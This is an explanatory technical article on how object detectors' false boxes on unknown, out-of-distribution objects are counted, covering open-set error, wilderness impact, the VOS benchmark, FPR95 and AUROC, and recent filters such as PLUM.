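# Hallucinated detections: how object detectors' false reports on near and far out-of-distribution images are counted

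## What a detector reports, and when a detection is a hallucination

An object detector, such as those used in driver-assistance systems and surveillance cameras, is software that finds the objects in a picture, draws a box around each and names it. Developers train it on photographs in which people have already drawn the boxes and named them from a fixed list. The list for PASCAL-VOC, a widely used training set, has 20 names, including horse, dog, car and person. BDD100K, a set of road scenes, has a shorter list of things that matter in traffic. Researchers call the categories on a detector's list in-distribution (ID) classes. Any other kind of object is out-of-distribution (OOD), or unknown. A hallucinated detection is a box labelled with an ID class where no object of any ID class is present.

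The running example is a photograph of a zebra on open grass. The detector was trained on PASCAL-VOC, so its classes include "horse" but not "zebra".

### From photograph to list of boxes

A detector begins with far more rectangles than it will report. In the two-stage design that Ren, He and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Faster R-CNN*, the network places nine reference rectangles, in three sizes and three proportions, at every position of a grid, which makes about 20,000 for a 1000 by 600 pixel image. A small sub-network adjusts each rectangle and gives it an objectness score, an estimate of whether the region holds an object the detector should report or only background. Ren and colleagues define objectness as membership in the set of object classes. A zebra is not in that set, so if it scores high, it does so because it resembles something that is.

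Intersection over union (IoU) is the usual measure of how much two boxes overlap. It is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted sideways from the other by 50 pixels, share 5,000 pixels and together cover 15,000, so their IoU is one third. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1.

Faster R-CNN removes some of the candidate regions that overlap heavily, leaving about 2,000. At test time, Ren and colleagues passed at most 300 of these, the ones with the highest objectness scores, to a second stage. That stage scores each region for every class on the list and for background, and corrects its rectangle again.

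*DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection* (Zhao, Lv and colleagues, 2023) describes two steps that turn these scored boxes into a report. First, the software discards every box whose score is below the confidence threshold. Then, if two remaining boxes overlap by more than a set IoU, it drops the one with the lower score. This second step, called non-maximum suppression, is needed because a detector tends to put several boxes on one object.

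Suppose the network outputs a "horse" box for the zebra with a score of 0.63, a second "horse" box in nearly the same place at 0.41, a "cow" box at 0.30, and a few dozen boxes below 0.25. A threshold of 0.25 removes the few dozen, and suppression removes the second "horse" box. If the software runs suppression separately for each class, as is common, the "cow" box remains, and one zebra has produced two hallucinated detections. With a threshold of 0.7, the network reports nothing for the same photograph.

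A count of hallucinations therefore means little without its threshold, and there is no agreed value. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025), which supplies one of the main benchmarks in this field, uses 0.25, the default in the YOLO family of detectors. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) uses the threshold that gives each detector its best accuracy on its ID classes.

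That accuracy is nearly always measured as mean average precision (mAP). To compute average precision for one class, such as "horse", an evaluator ranks all the "horse" boxes in a test set by confidence and works down the ranking. Under the PASCAL-VOC rules, a box is correct if its IoU with a labelled horse is at least 0.5 and no higher-ranked box has already been matched to that horse. At each step the evaluator notes precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of labelled horses found so far). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is the mean of average precision over all classes.

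False boxes with low scores sit at the bottom of this ranking, where they have almost no effect on average precision. Zhao and colleagues tested YOLOv8 on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, and got their best average precision, 52.9, with the confidence threshold at 0.001. Raising the threshold to 0.05 lowered the figure to 51.2. Nobody would run a camera at 0.001, because it would report too many false boxes. A detector can therefore have a good mAP and still produce many false boxes. An ID test set may also contain few unknown objects to trigger them.

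### Where object and background part ways

Object detectors differ in when they reject a region as background. Faster R-CNN can do so at two stages, using the objectness score in the first and the background score in the second, but in ordinary use neither filter is strict. According to Wu and colleagues, the first stage only ranks regions against each other, so some always pass, and standard software ignores the background score and reports the highest-scoring object class. When they discarded every region whose highest score was for background, precision on PASCAL-VOC rose from 0.54 to 0.70 and recall fell from 0.70 to 0.65. mAP fell only from 0.402 to 0.391.

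YOLO works in a single pass. In the original version, which Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) presented in *You Only Look Once*, the network divides the picture into a 7 by 7 grid and predicts two boxes per cell, 98 in all. The score of a box for a class is a product:

Pr(class | object) × Pr(object) × IoU

The last two factors form one number, the network's confidence that the box holds an object and fits it well. The first factor is the conditional probability of a class, such as "horse", given that the cell contains an object. Training corrects the class scores only in cells that contain a labelled object, so the network is not trained to keep them low on anything else, and only the confidence factor protects against a false horse detection. For the zebra, a confidence of 0.7 and a conditional horse score of 0.9 multiply to 0.63.

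Later YOLO versions merged the two numbers. YOLOv8 has no separate objectness branch, as *Student Classroom Behavior Recognition Based on Improved YOLOv8s* (2026) points out, and it treats a region as background when its score for every class is low. YOLOv8 still needs non-maximum suppression, but the design in *YOLOv10* (2024) does not, because training assigns a single prediction to each object.

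RT-DETR, built by Zhao and colleagues, also works without suppression. It picks a fixed number of the highest-scoring locations in the encoded image, and a decoder turns each one into a box with class scores. Objectness is implicit here too, because training penalises confident predictions on background.

Wu and colleagues treat all three designs as variants of one procedure, in which the detector first decides whether a region is foreground and then classifies it. They argue that ordinary training fixes the boundary between foreground and background only where the training images supply examples. This fits how Faster R-CNN is trained. A candidate region counts as background if its IoU with every labelled object is below 0.3, so the network would learn to reject zebras if they appeared unlabelled in the training images, but would have no examples to learn this from if the images contained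 no zebras.

Whatever its design, a detector with a closed list of classes must either give the zebra a wrong name or return no box, because the list has no entry for "some other animal". Montoya and colleagues regard both outcomes as dangerous, although detectors are trained to produce the second. If a car's detector returns no box for a zebra in the road, it has worked as trained, but the obstacle goes unreported.

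Researchers have tried to add a third outcome. Some train the detector with an extra "unknown" class. Others leave the detector alone and attach an OOD filter, a second step that scores each reported box and rejects those that look unlike ID objects. In the notation of Wu and colleagues, the detector f turns an image I into a set of pairs (b, y), each a box and its name. The filter g gives each box a score, and if g(b, I) reaches a cut-off τ, the name y changes to "ood". For an image that contains no object of any ID class, the number of hallucinations is

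the number of pairs (b, y) in f(I) with g(b, I) < τ.

Without a filter, the hallucination count on OOD images is the number of boxes the detector produces. FPR95 and AUROC, the most widely used metrics in the literature, measure how well a filter separates ID boxes from OOD ones. A filter can only act on boxes the detector has produced, so a zebra with no box stays unreported.

### Sorting the errors

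Ordinary error analysis does not separate hallucinated detections from a detector's other mistakes. The common tool, introduced in *TIDE* (2020), sorts mistakes into six types by class name and overlap with labelled objects. *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection* (Adeniji, 2026) applies this tool and gives the usual cut-offs. A box with an IoU of 0.5 or more with a labelled object counts as a detection of that object. A box with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 is badly placed, and a box with an IoU below 0.1 with every labelled object is a background error.

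| In the photograph | Detector's output | Error type | Hallucinated detection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | "Cow", well placed | Classification | No |
| Horse | "Horse", around the head only | Localization | No |
| Horse | "Cow", around the head only | Classification and localization | No |
| Horse | "Horse", twice | Duplicate | No |
| Horse | No box | Missed object | No |
| Zebra | "Horse" | Background | Yes |
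| Bare grass | "Horse" | Background | Yes |
| Zebra | No box | None | No |

The last row is blank because an evaluator can count ignored unknown objects only after somebody has labelled them. Missed-object errors count labelled objects and the other error types count predictions, as *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (2026) explains, so a zebra with neither a label nor a predicted box enters neither total.

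*What's in the Black Box?* (2022) defines a background error as a detection that overlaps no object from any target class, which covers both the zebra and the bare grass. For someone who wants to know how a detector treats unknown things, these are different failures, because the detector misnamed a real animal in the first case and there was nothing to find in the second. Tests of hallucination differ on whether to count both. Wu and colleagues count every box on an image free of ID objects, and one of their image sets includes backgrounds with no recognisable object. The absolute open-set error, an older measure, counts only unknown objects that received an ID name.

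When an image contains an unknown object, that object may not be what caused the false detection. Wu and colleagues mapped which parts of an image contributed most to YOLOv10's false detections. Many false bird detections occurred in green, tree-filled scenes, with the strongest activation on the vegetation. They suggest that the network had learned to predict "bird" from either a bird or its usual surroundings. Such maps are only suggestive, but they are a reason to distinguish detections caused by unknown objects from those caused by the background where the labels allow it.

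How the toolbox sorts a false box also depends on nearby objects. If a keeper stands in front of the zebra, the false "horse" box may overlap the keeper with an IoU of 0.15. Because "person" is on the list, the toolbox counts the box as a detection of the keeper with both the wrong class and the wrong location. Most hallucination tests avoid this problem by using only images that contain no ID objects.

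### Unknown to which detector?

Whether an object is out-of-distribution depends on the classes the detector was trained to detect. COCO's labels include "zebra", so the example photograph is in-distribution for a detector trained on COCO. Horses are out-of-distribution for a detector trained on BDD100K, and Wu and colleagues found that such a detector reported more than 1,000 pedestrians in photographs of horses.

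The phrase "out-of-distribution" also covers changes in how known categories look, such as a horse in a blizzard or in watercolour. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a paper about models that combine images and text, calls this covariate shift and distinguishes it from semantic shift, in which the test images contain categories that had no label in training. A detector that fails on the horse in a blizzard has missed or misnamed a known object. The tests of near and far unknown objects are about semantic shift. Covariate shift can also cause hallucinations without any unknown object, for instance when a detector draws a "sheep" box around a snowdrift.

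An OOD image does not always lead to a hallucination. Montoya and colleagues ran Faster R-CNN on the standard OOD test images and counted those on which it reported no boxes. The detector trained on PASCAL-VOC reported none on 27% of the images in one set and 36% in the other. For the detector trained on BDD100K, the figures were 59% and 45%. False boxes also occur on ID images, where they are one reason precision falls below 1, along with duplicates and badly placed boxes.

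Medical imaging has the same distinction. *Hallucination Detection in Virtually-Stained Histology* (Oh, Falahkheirkhah and colleagues, 2024) studies software that predicts how a tissue sample would look after chemical staining, and concludes that OOD status is "neither necessary nor sufficient for hallucination". Its definition of hallucination is wider, covering any output that departs from the true image, so a detector that called a horse a cow would also be hallucinating. Staining software can also render an unfamiliar tissue correctly, whereas a detector whose closed list of classes omits zebras can never name one correctly. Any box it puts on a zebra is an error, however good the network.

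### Near and far

The division of unknown objects into near and far comes from image classification, where software assigns one label to a whole image. In a standard test, researchers train a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, including horse. They then measure how well a filter picks out unfamiliar images mixed in with familiar ones. The unfamiliar images can come from CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of the same size and style in other categories, including camels and cattle, or from SVHN, which contains house numbers cropped from street photographs. OpenOOD, which Wu and colleagues describe as the standard benchmark for classifiers, lists CIFAR-100 as near and SVHN as far.

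Classifiers have more trouble recognizing near out-of-distribution images than far ones. A camel shares legs, hide and pasture with a horse, so a filter that looks for unfamiliar features finds few. A house number is easier to flag because it shares almost nothing with any of the ten classes.

A detector complicates this ordering because it can return no box for a strange object, whereas a classifier has to assign one of its classes even to a house number. When there is no box, the filter has no mistake to catch. "Harder" can therefore mean that an object draws more false boxes, that a filter rejects fewer of them, or that the object more often goes unreported, and these need not increase together. According to Wu and colleagues, OpenOOD had no object-detection tests as of March 2025, so the groups that applied near and far to detectors each defined the two for themselves. Montoya and colleagues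 classed the zebra, fox and leopard as near for PASCAL-VOC.

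## Counting unknown objects in labelled images: the open-set tests of 2018 to 2021

Researchers counted detectors' errors on all unknown objects together before anyone sorted those objects into near and far. They called the test conditions open-set, meaning that the images contain objects from categories the detector was not trained to recognize. An early count came from robotics, where a robot driving around a building keeps encountering such objects.

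### Dropout sampling on rendered rooms

Miller, Nicholson and colleagues (2017) used SSD, a single-pass detector like YOLO, in *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions*, which appeared at a robotics conference in 2018. They fine-tuned the detector on COCO and tested it on 30,000 rendered images of indoor scenes from the synthetic dataset SceneNet RGB-D. The scenes contain 182 kinds of object, 100 of which match no COCO class. Because the scenes are computer-generated, the dataset records the outline and name of every object, including the unknown ones. Photographs rarely have such complete labels, since annotators usually box only the classes they care about.

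The team wanted to know whether a detector's uncertainty could expose its mistakes on unknown objects. Dropout, a common training technique, switches off a random part of the network at each training step. Miller and colleagues left it on at test time and ran each image through the network up to 42 times, so that each pass gave slightly different boxes and scores. Their software grouped boxes with an IoU of at least 0.95 and averaged the class scores within each group. From the averages q_i it computed the entropy:

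H = −Σ q_i log q_i

Entropy is near zero when one class takes almost all the probability, and rises as the probability spreads over several classes. If the passes over the zebra average 0.9 for "horse" and 0.1 for "cow", the entropy is 0.33 (with natural logarithms). An even split gives 0.69. The software rejects any group whose entropy exceeds a cut-off, so a cut-off of 0.64 would remove the evenly split group and keep the one that averages 0.9 for "horse".

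Miller and colleagues measured absolute open-set error (A-OSE), the number of groups that pass the entropy test, carry the name of a known class and fall on unknown objects. They treat a group as falling on an unknown object if no known object overlaps it with an IoU of 0.5 or more. As written, this rule also counts a "chair" box on bare carpet or a loose box around a real chair. A-OSE counts boxes, so one object can add several errors. In a campus photograph, plain SSD reported a drinks shelf as four refrigerators, which adds four errors.

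The results depend on where one sets the cut-off. F1 in the table is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Detector | Cut-off chosen for | F1 | A-OSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SSD | No entropy test | 0.220 | 18,331 |
| SSD with entropy test, one pass | Best F1 | 0.227 | 12,638 |
| Dropout sampling, 10 passes | Best F1 | 0.270 | 20,991 |
| Dropout sampling, 42 passes | Best F1 | 0.309 | 32,034 |
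| Dropout sampling, 10 passes | Same F1 as plain SSD | 0.220 | 8,225 |
| Dropout sampling, 42 passes | Same F1 as plain SSD | 0.220 | 9,256 |

At equal F1, dropout sampling roughly halved the open-set error, which supports the paper's claim that the method reduces it. When the cut-off was chosen for the best F1, however, the error rose, by about 75% with 42 passes. The entropy test without dropout removed almost a third of the errors at a slightly better F1, and it needed one 0.05-second pass instead of 42 passes.

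Some of the rise may come from counting the same object more than once. In one image that Miller and colleagues show, a single pass produced 9 detections, while 42 passes produced 393, which the software sorted into 29 groups. They chose a strict IoU threshold of 0.95 because lower values merged neighbouring objects, and they accepted that one object would often end up in several groups. Each group on an unknown object then counts as a separate error. The F1 scores have the same problem, because each correctly named group on a known object counts as a separate success.

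### Mixing in images without known objects

In *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020) focused on the size of the problem in standard detectors rather than on a remedy. They trained Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and YOLOv2 on the 20 PASCAL-VOC classes. Their opening figure shows pictures with elephants, clocks, scissors and wrenches, none of which belong to those classes. Faster R-CNN reported a cow with a score of 0.96 and a horse with 0.93, and RetinaNet reported a cow with 0.77.

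Dhamija and colleagues objected that the usual tests on PASCAL-VOC and COCO overestimate how well detectors will do in the real world. Those tests penalise a false box, but they do not show whether an unknown object or a random background texture set it off. The three detectors also reject unwanted regions in different ways:

- Faster R-CNN has a background score that standard software ignores. Dhamija and colleagues give the reason: even on known objects, the background probability is higher than that of the correct class.
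- RetinaNet scores each class separately, and the scores need not add up to 1. It rejects a region only if every score is low.
- YOLOv2 relies on its objectness score, but Dhamija and colleagues found this high on many unknown objects too and suggested calling it "generic objectness".

Joseph, Khan and colleagues (2021) write in *Towards Open World Object Detection* that they based their detector on Faster R-CNN because it coped best of the three with unknown objects.

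When an image's labels are incomplete, an evaluator cannot always tell what a false box covers. Dhamija and colleagues' protocol therefore includes some images that contain no known class, where any box labelled as a known class is wrong. Later benchmarks used only images of this kind.

Joseph and colleagues ran such a test by adding an equal number of COCO images of unknown objects to the PASCAL-VOC test set, which lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 81.9 to 77.1. The dropout sampling method of Miller and colleagues did worse, falling from 78.2 to 71.1. This is a reason not to generalise from the gain at equal F1 on rendered rooms, though it does not contradict that gain, because the data and the measure both differ.

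### Wilderness impact

Dhamija and colleagues proposed a measure for the mixed test, wilderness impact (WI). It compares precision on the known-class images alone with precision after the unknown objects come in:

WI = P_K / P_(K∪U) − 1

Let T be the number of correct boxes, F the number of ordinary false boxes on the known-class images, and A the number of false boxes that the unknown objects add. Then

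P_K = T / (T + F)

P_(K∪U) = T / (T + F + A)

T is the same in both lines, provided the confidence threshold stays fixed, because the added images contain nothing the detector could correctly find. Dividing the first line by the second cancels T and leaves (T + F + A) / (T + F), which is 1 + A / (T + F). Therefore

WI = A / (T + F)

Wilderness impact (WI) is the number of false boxes caused by unknown objects, divided by the number of all boxes reported on known-class images. Suppose a detector reports 80 correct boxes and 20 ordinary errors, and unknown objects draw another 10 boxes. WI is then 10/100, or 0.10. The same value follows from precision, which falls from 0.80 to 80/110, or about 0.73. Dividing the first precision by the second gives 1.10, and subtracting 1 gives 0.10.

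*Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* (Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani, 2022) gives the same formula with A-OSE in the numerator. This version is exact only if each extra false box lies on an unknown object. If the detector also draws a "bird" box on empty foliage in one of the added images, precision falls and WI rises, but a strict count of misnamed objects does not change.

### How the two measures became standard

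Joseph and colleagues set a harder task, in which detectors had to label unfamiliar objects "unknown" and later learn their names when a person supplied them. They treated the 20 PASCAL-VOC classes as known and the other 60 COCO classes as unknown, and scored detectors with WI and A-OSE alongside mAP. *ORDER*, a 2021 paper on road scenes, and several other papers adopted the operating point that Joseph and colleagues chose for WI.

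Their own detector, ORE, adds three things to Faster R-CNN. During training it treats regions with high objectness that match no label as provisional unknown objects. It also pushes the network's internal features for different classes apart. At test time it combines a box's class scores into a single number, called an energy, which it uses to classify the object as known or unknown.

In the first stage of the test, before the detectors learned any of the 60 unknown classes, plain Faster R-CNN had a WI of 0.070, an A-OSE of 13,396 and a mAP of 56.2. ORE lowered WI to 0.022 and A-OSE to 8,234, with a mAP of 56.3. In the sample pictures, ORE correctly labels a zebra "unknown" but mislabels one of the giraffes as a horse.

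To set ORE's boundary between known and unknown energies, Joseph and colleagues used a validation set that contained labelled unknown objects, which Hosoya and colleagues remark could be regarded as leakage. A comparison detector with access to the labels of all 80 classes, including those treated as unknown, still scored 7,080 on A-OSE. That is more than half of the 13,396 errors, so much of the total looks like ordinary confusion between classes at a low threshold.

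Another of their experiments shows that a separate measure is useful because mAP can miss an increase in open-set errors. After ORE had learned 20 further classes, Joseph and colleagues varied how many stored examples of each class it rehearsed. Raising the minimum from 50 to 100 left mAP at about 39, but A-OSE rose from 7,772 to 11,065 and WI from 0.015 to 0.041.

### What moves the numbers

Either measure can change even when a detector is just as likely to misname an unknown object. The first row of this table repeats the worked example, and each later row changes one thing.

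| Change | Correct boxes | Ordinary errors | Boxes on unknowns (A-OSE) | WI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 | 20 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Twice as many images of unknown objects | 80 | 20 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 100 more errors on known-class images | 80 | 120 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Higher confidence threshold | 40 | 5 | 2 | 0.04 |

A-OSE grows with the number of unknown objects in the test set, so the 18,331 errors of plain SSD on rendered rooms and the 13,396 of Faster R-CNN on photographs are not comparable. WI has the same weakness unless the mixture of images stays fixed. WI can also improve when a detector gets worse on known-class images. In the third row, precision on those images has fallen from 0.80 to 0.40, but WI has improved because the new errors enlarge its denominator.

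The detector in the last row reports fewer objects, which lowers both measures but also loses half of the correct detections. A detector that returned no boxes at all would have a perfect A-OSE of zero. Joseph and colleagues guard against this for WI by measuring it at a recall of 0.8, with each detector's threshold set so that it finds 80% of the known objects.

A-OSE depends on a fixed confidence threshold. Hosoya and colleagues found in the public code that the usual figures count every box with a confidence of at least 0.05, a condition the papers do not clearly state. Few applications would run a detector at such a low threshold. The fixed threshold also favours detectors that give low scores in general. Halving all of a detector's scores would leave their order unchanged but remove every box originally scored between 0.05 and 0.10 from the count.

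Hosoya and colleagues plotted A-OSE and WI for several detectors over the whole range of confidence thresholds and found that the detectors' ranking depended on the threshold. They recommend average precision for unknown objects as well as known ones, because it covers the whole trade-off between precision and recall.

### What counts as an unknown object

Hosoya and colleagues also argue that A-OSE and WI cover only one direction of error. They reflect cases where a zebra is reported as a horse, but not those where a horse is reported as "unknown", which matters once a detector has that extra label. The mAP that papers report beside the two measures does fall when this happens, which partly makes up for the omission. However, none of the three figures shows whether the detector found an unknown object, such as the zebra, or ignored it.

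Their more basic objection is that the task of detecting every unknown object is poorly defined. To score a detector, an evaluator needs to know what it should have found, and "everything not on the list" does not settle this. Hosoya and colleagues ask whether a car's tyres, mirrors and headlights count as objects. COCO labels 80 classes, but its photographs also contain many other things that nobody has boxed. A test that uses 60 of those classes as the unknown objects leaves out everything that was never labelled.

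This problem affects a count of hallucinations less than a score for finding unknown objects. A "horse" box on a tyre is false whether or not a tyre counts as an object, so the evaluator only has to know that no horse is there. Hosoya and colleagues likewise describe evaluation as feasible when the aim is to detect known objects without being distracted by unknown ones. But calculating the share of unknown objects that a detector misnames requires a full count of unknown objects as the denominator, and therefore a stated range of what counts as one.

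Their solution is to state in advance which kinds of object count. For example, a detector might be trained to recognise some animals and have to label all other animals "unknown", while ignoring everything that is not an animal. They built a test like this from 96 kinds of animal in Open Images, a large photograph collection, with a quarter of the kinds known and the rest unknown. They compared published methods with a simple baseline, which labels a box "unknown" when the highest class score is not far enough above the second highest.

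On this test the baseline, which used an ordinary Faster R-CNN, reached an average precision of 34.2 for unknown animals, and ORE reached 15.6. OpenDet, the method of *Expanding Low Density Latent Regions for Open Set Object Detection* (2022), had achieved the best results on A-OSE and WI but reached 33.0 here. It beat the baseline on unfamiliar traffic signs, though its average precision was only 9.9. Good results on the older measures were therefore a poor guide to whether a method could find unknown objects.

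Restricting the range also makes the unknown objects resemble the known ones. In the split that Joseph and colleagues used, the 60 unknown classes include four animals, such as the zebra, along with kitchenware, sports equipment and electronics. A-OSE counts a "horse" box on a zebra and a "bottle" box on a piece of kitchenware in the same total, which doesn't show whether near or far objects caused the errors.

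*Open-Set Object Detection Using Classification-free Object Proposal and Instance-level Contrastive Learning* (2022) partly answers the objection. It accepts that incomplete labels bias any test of unknown objects. For a fairer test, it reorganises GraspNet-1Billion, a fully annotated dataset, and reports the recall of unknown objects alongside WI and A-OSE. Complete labels establish what the detector should have found in those images, but only for the kinds of object the dataset contains. The field still had no agreed definition of the problem when Ammar, Kiselov and colleagues (2024) worked towards a "unified problem formulation" in *Open-Set Object Detection*.

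The totals from these tests are now mainly of historical interest, because they describe SSD and early versions of Faster R-CNN. Of the two measures, A-OSE has the clearer successor. Montoya and colleagues (2025) divide it by the number of labelled unknown objects to get normalized open-set error (nOSE), so the result does not depend on the size of the test set. Wu and colleagues (2025) use a count that does not require unknown objects to be labelled.

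## The VOS benchmark: images on which every detection is wrong

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, avoided the labelling that A-OSE requires by choosing photographs from COCO and OpenImages that, as far as they could see, showed no object of any ID class. Any box that a detector reports on such a photograph is therefore wrong, and the evaluator does not need to know what objects the photograph shows or where they are.

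### The rule and its two halves

Du and colleagues built two tests, one for a detector trained on PASCAL-VOC and one for a detector trained on BDD100K. Each test has a set of ID images and two sets of OOD images, one from COCO and one from OpenImages. They checked the OOD images by hand for objects of the ID classes, but later audits found such objects in some of them.

The benchmark labels each box by the image it comes from, regardless of what the box contains, so every box on an OOD image counts as OOD and every box on an ID image counts as ID. Treating every box on an ID image as ID is also a simplification. If a PASCAL-VOC test photograph shows a horse with a zebra behind it, a false "horse" box on the zebra counts as ID, and a filter scores lower for rejecting it.

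The benchmark takes its name from a training method, virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), which teaches a detector about unknown objects without showing it any. Just before its final scores, Faster R-CNN describes each region by a list of numbers, called features. Du and colleagues model the features of each class as a Gaussian cloud around the class average. They draw 10,000 random points from each cloud and keep the least likely one, which lies near the edge of the class and stands in for an unknown object. During the last third of training, an extra penalty pushes real objects and these invented ones towards different energies. VOS uses a weighted version of ORE's energy:

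E = −log Σ w_k exp(f_k)

Here f_k is the raw score for class k and w_k is a learned weight. A high score for any class makes the energy low. At test time, a small network converts the energy into a probability that the box is ID, and this probability serves as the OOD filter. VOS did not reduce accuracy on the ID classes, with an mAP on PASCAL-VOC of 48.9 with VOS and 48.7 without.

### FPR95 and AUROC, step by step

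Du and colleagues took their two measures from image classification. To compute FPR95, an evaluator

1. runs the detector on the ID and OOD images and discards every box below the confidence threshold;
2. has the filter score each remaining box, with a higher score meaning a more familiar one;
3. finds the cut-off that 95% of the ID boxes reach;
4. divides the number of OOD boxes that reach the cut-off by the number of all OOD boxes.

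ID is the positive class here. A true positive is an ID box that the filter accepts, and a false positive is a hallucinated (OOD) box that it accepts. A lower FPR95 is better.

FPR95 describes the filter at one cut-off, whereas AUROC covers all of them. As the cut-off moves from strict to lenient, the filter accepts more boxes of both kinds:

TPR = accepted ID boxes / all ID boxes

FPR = accepted OOD boxes / all OOD boxes

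AUROC is the area under the curve of TPR against FPR. It equals the probability that a random ID box scores higher than a random OOD box, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose a filter scores 20 ID boxes and 5 OOD boxes. The three lowest ID scores are 0.20, 0.45 and 0.60, and the other 17 are above 0.80. The OOD boxes score 0.10, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.70. To accept 95% of the ID boxes, or 19, the filter needs a cut-off of 0.45. Two of the five OOD boxes score above that, so FPR95 is 0.40. For AUROC, the evaluator compares each OOD box with all 20 ID boxes. The ID box scores higher in 20, 19, 19, 18 and 17 comparisons, or 93 out of 100, so AUROC is 0.93.

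FPR95 depends on which class is treated as positive, but AUROC does not. If OOD were the positive class, FPR95 would be the share of ID boxes that the filter removes when it catches 95% of the OOD boxes.

### How a rate hides a count

Both measures are rates, and neither depends on how many false boxes the detector produced. Suppose one detector reports 700 boxes on a set of OOD images, another reports 3,000 on the same images, and a filter accepts 40% of the boxes from each. FPR95 is 0.40 for both, but 280 hallucinations remain from the first detector and 1,200 from the second.

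Published scores rarely come with the number of boxes used to compute them. Lee, Park and Kang (2026) report these numbers in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* for the ordinary Faster R-CNN detectors released with the benchmark. They used confidence thresholds of 0.5728 for PASCAL-VOC and 0.4006 for BDD100K, which gave the best F1 on ID images. The table combines their box counts with the image counts from Du and colleagues.

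| Detector trained on | Test images from | Images | Boxes | Boxes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | PASCAL-VOC (ID) | 4,952 | 17,155 | 3.5 |
| PASCAL-VOC | COCO (OOD) | 930 | 1,216 | 1.3 |
| PASCAL-VOC | OpenImages (OOD) | 1,761 | 2,171 | 1.2 |
| BDD100K | BDD100K (ID) | 10,000 | 206,339 | 20.6 |
| BDD100K | COCO (OOD) | 1,880 | 2,382 | 1.3 |
| BDD100K | OpenImages (OOD) | 1,761 | 1,312 | 0.7 |

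Two detectors can have nearly the same FPR95 and still leave different numbers of hallucinations. ODIN is a filter that flattens the differences between a box's class scores and then takes the highest. On OpenImages, its FPR95 was 59.47% for the PASCAL-VOC detector and 59.45% for the BDD100K detector. Multiplying each rate by that detector's number of boxes gives about 1,290 remaining hallucinations for PASCAL-VOC and 780 for BDD100K, from the same number of images.

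In an appendix, Du and colleagues report that their VOS-trained BDD100K detector also produced 25% more boxes on OOD images than an ordinary Faster R-CNN. They describe this as an improvement, since a filter can only flag an unknown object that has a box, but the extra boxes offset part of the reduction in hallucinations. On COCO images, an energy filter accepted 60% of the ordinary detector's boxes, and VOS accepted 44% of its own. If the 25% increase applies to those images, VOS produces 125 boxes for every 100 from the ordinary detector, and about 55 remain after filtering, compared with 60. The number of hallucinations would then fall by only about 8%, although FPR95 falls by about a quarter.

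A stricter confidence threshold can reduce the number of hallucinations while raising FPR95. Suppose it removes 400 of the 700 boxes in the earlier example, mostly ones the filter would have rejected anyway, and the filter accepts 180 of the remaining 300. The number of hallucinations falls from 280 to 180, but FPR95 rises from 0.40 to 0.60.

The 95% setting also rejects boxes on ordinary images. On the BDD100K test, it rejects 5% of 206,339 boxes, or about 10,300, roughly one per road scene. That is more than the 3,694 boxes the detector reported on the two OOD sets combined. Some of the rejected boxes were wrong, because the benchmark counts every box on an ID image as ID. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often unknown objects appear in a camera's view, which the benchmark's proportions don't estimate.

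### Images with no box

If the detector reports nothing on an OOD image, that image adds no box to FPR95 or AUROC, and deleting it would change neither score. Montoya and colleagues found that the BDD100K detector reports no box on 59% of the OpenImages pictures, so its published scores on that set describe about 40% of the images.

Montoya and colleagues also counted empty images for the detectors trained with VOS. In all four sets, the share was three to six percentage points lower than for ordinary detectors, which fits the larger number of boxes that Du and colleagues reported. The scores of an ordinary detector and a VOS detector are therefore based on different boxes, from partly different images.

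### How the scores stand in late 2026

Lee and colleagues compared 14 filters and training methods on the benchmark, including their own, PLUM. The simplest is MSP (maximum softmax probability), which uses the detector's highest class probability as the familiarity score. KNN, which is also used to reduce hallucination counts, measures how far a box's features lie from their nearest neighbours among ID features.

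Wilson, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *SAFE*, left the detector unchanged and trained a small network to judge its boxes. They had no unknown objects to train on, so they made substitutes by adding faint noise, calculated to increase the detector's error, to ordinary training images. The network learned to distinguish the features of objects in the clean images from those of the same objects in the noisy ones. It takes these features from four layers of the detector that, in their analysis, respond unusually strongly to unfamiliar input. SAFE still missed some look-alikes, such as an aeroplane on which it accepted "truck" and "car" boxes.

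PLUM needs no training. It averages the detector's features inside the box and measures how far the result lies from the nearest class average, giving more weight to directions in which ID objects vary little. It then ranks the box against ID boxes of similar size, keeping those that touch the edge of the image separate:

u = (1 + number of reference boxes that score no higher) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of reference boxes. A value of 0.05 means about 5% of comparable ID boxes look at least as unfamiliar as the box being scored. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the detector labeled a giraffe as a horse with confidence 0.96. PLUM gave that box 0.002, compared with 0.92 for a real horse.

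PLUM takes its features from the end of the backbone, the general-purpose part of the detector that comes before the layers built for the ID classes. On PASCAL-VOC, the method reached an AUROC of 93.0 with these features and 65.0 with features from the last layer before the class scores. Lee and colleagues reason that training does not push the later layers to preserve the information that distinguishes unknown objects.

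Each cell below gives FPR95 and then AUROC, both in percent.

| Method | PASCAL-VOC, COCO | PASCAL-VOC, OpenImages | BDD100K, COCO | BDD100K, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 72.0 / 83.2 | 74.6 / 81.4 | 80.8 / 75.9 | 79.0 / 77.1 |
| KNN | 60.3 / 84.7 | 60.8 / 82.0 | 42.5 / 90.1 | 39.4 / 90.8 |
| VOS | 46.4 / 89.6 | 54.4 / 85.7 | 45.9 / 86.5 | 37.0 / 88.7 |
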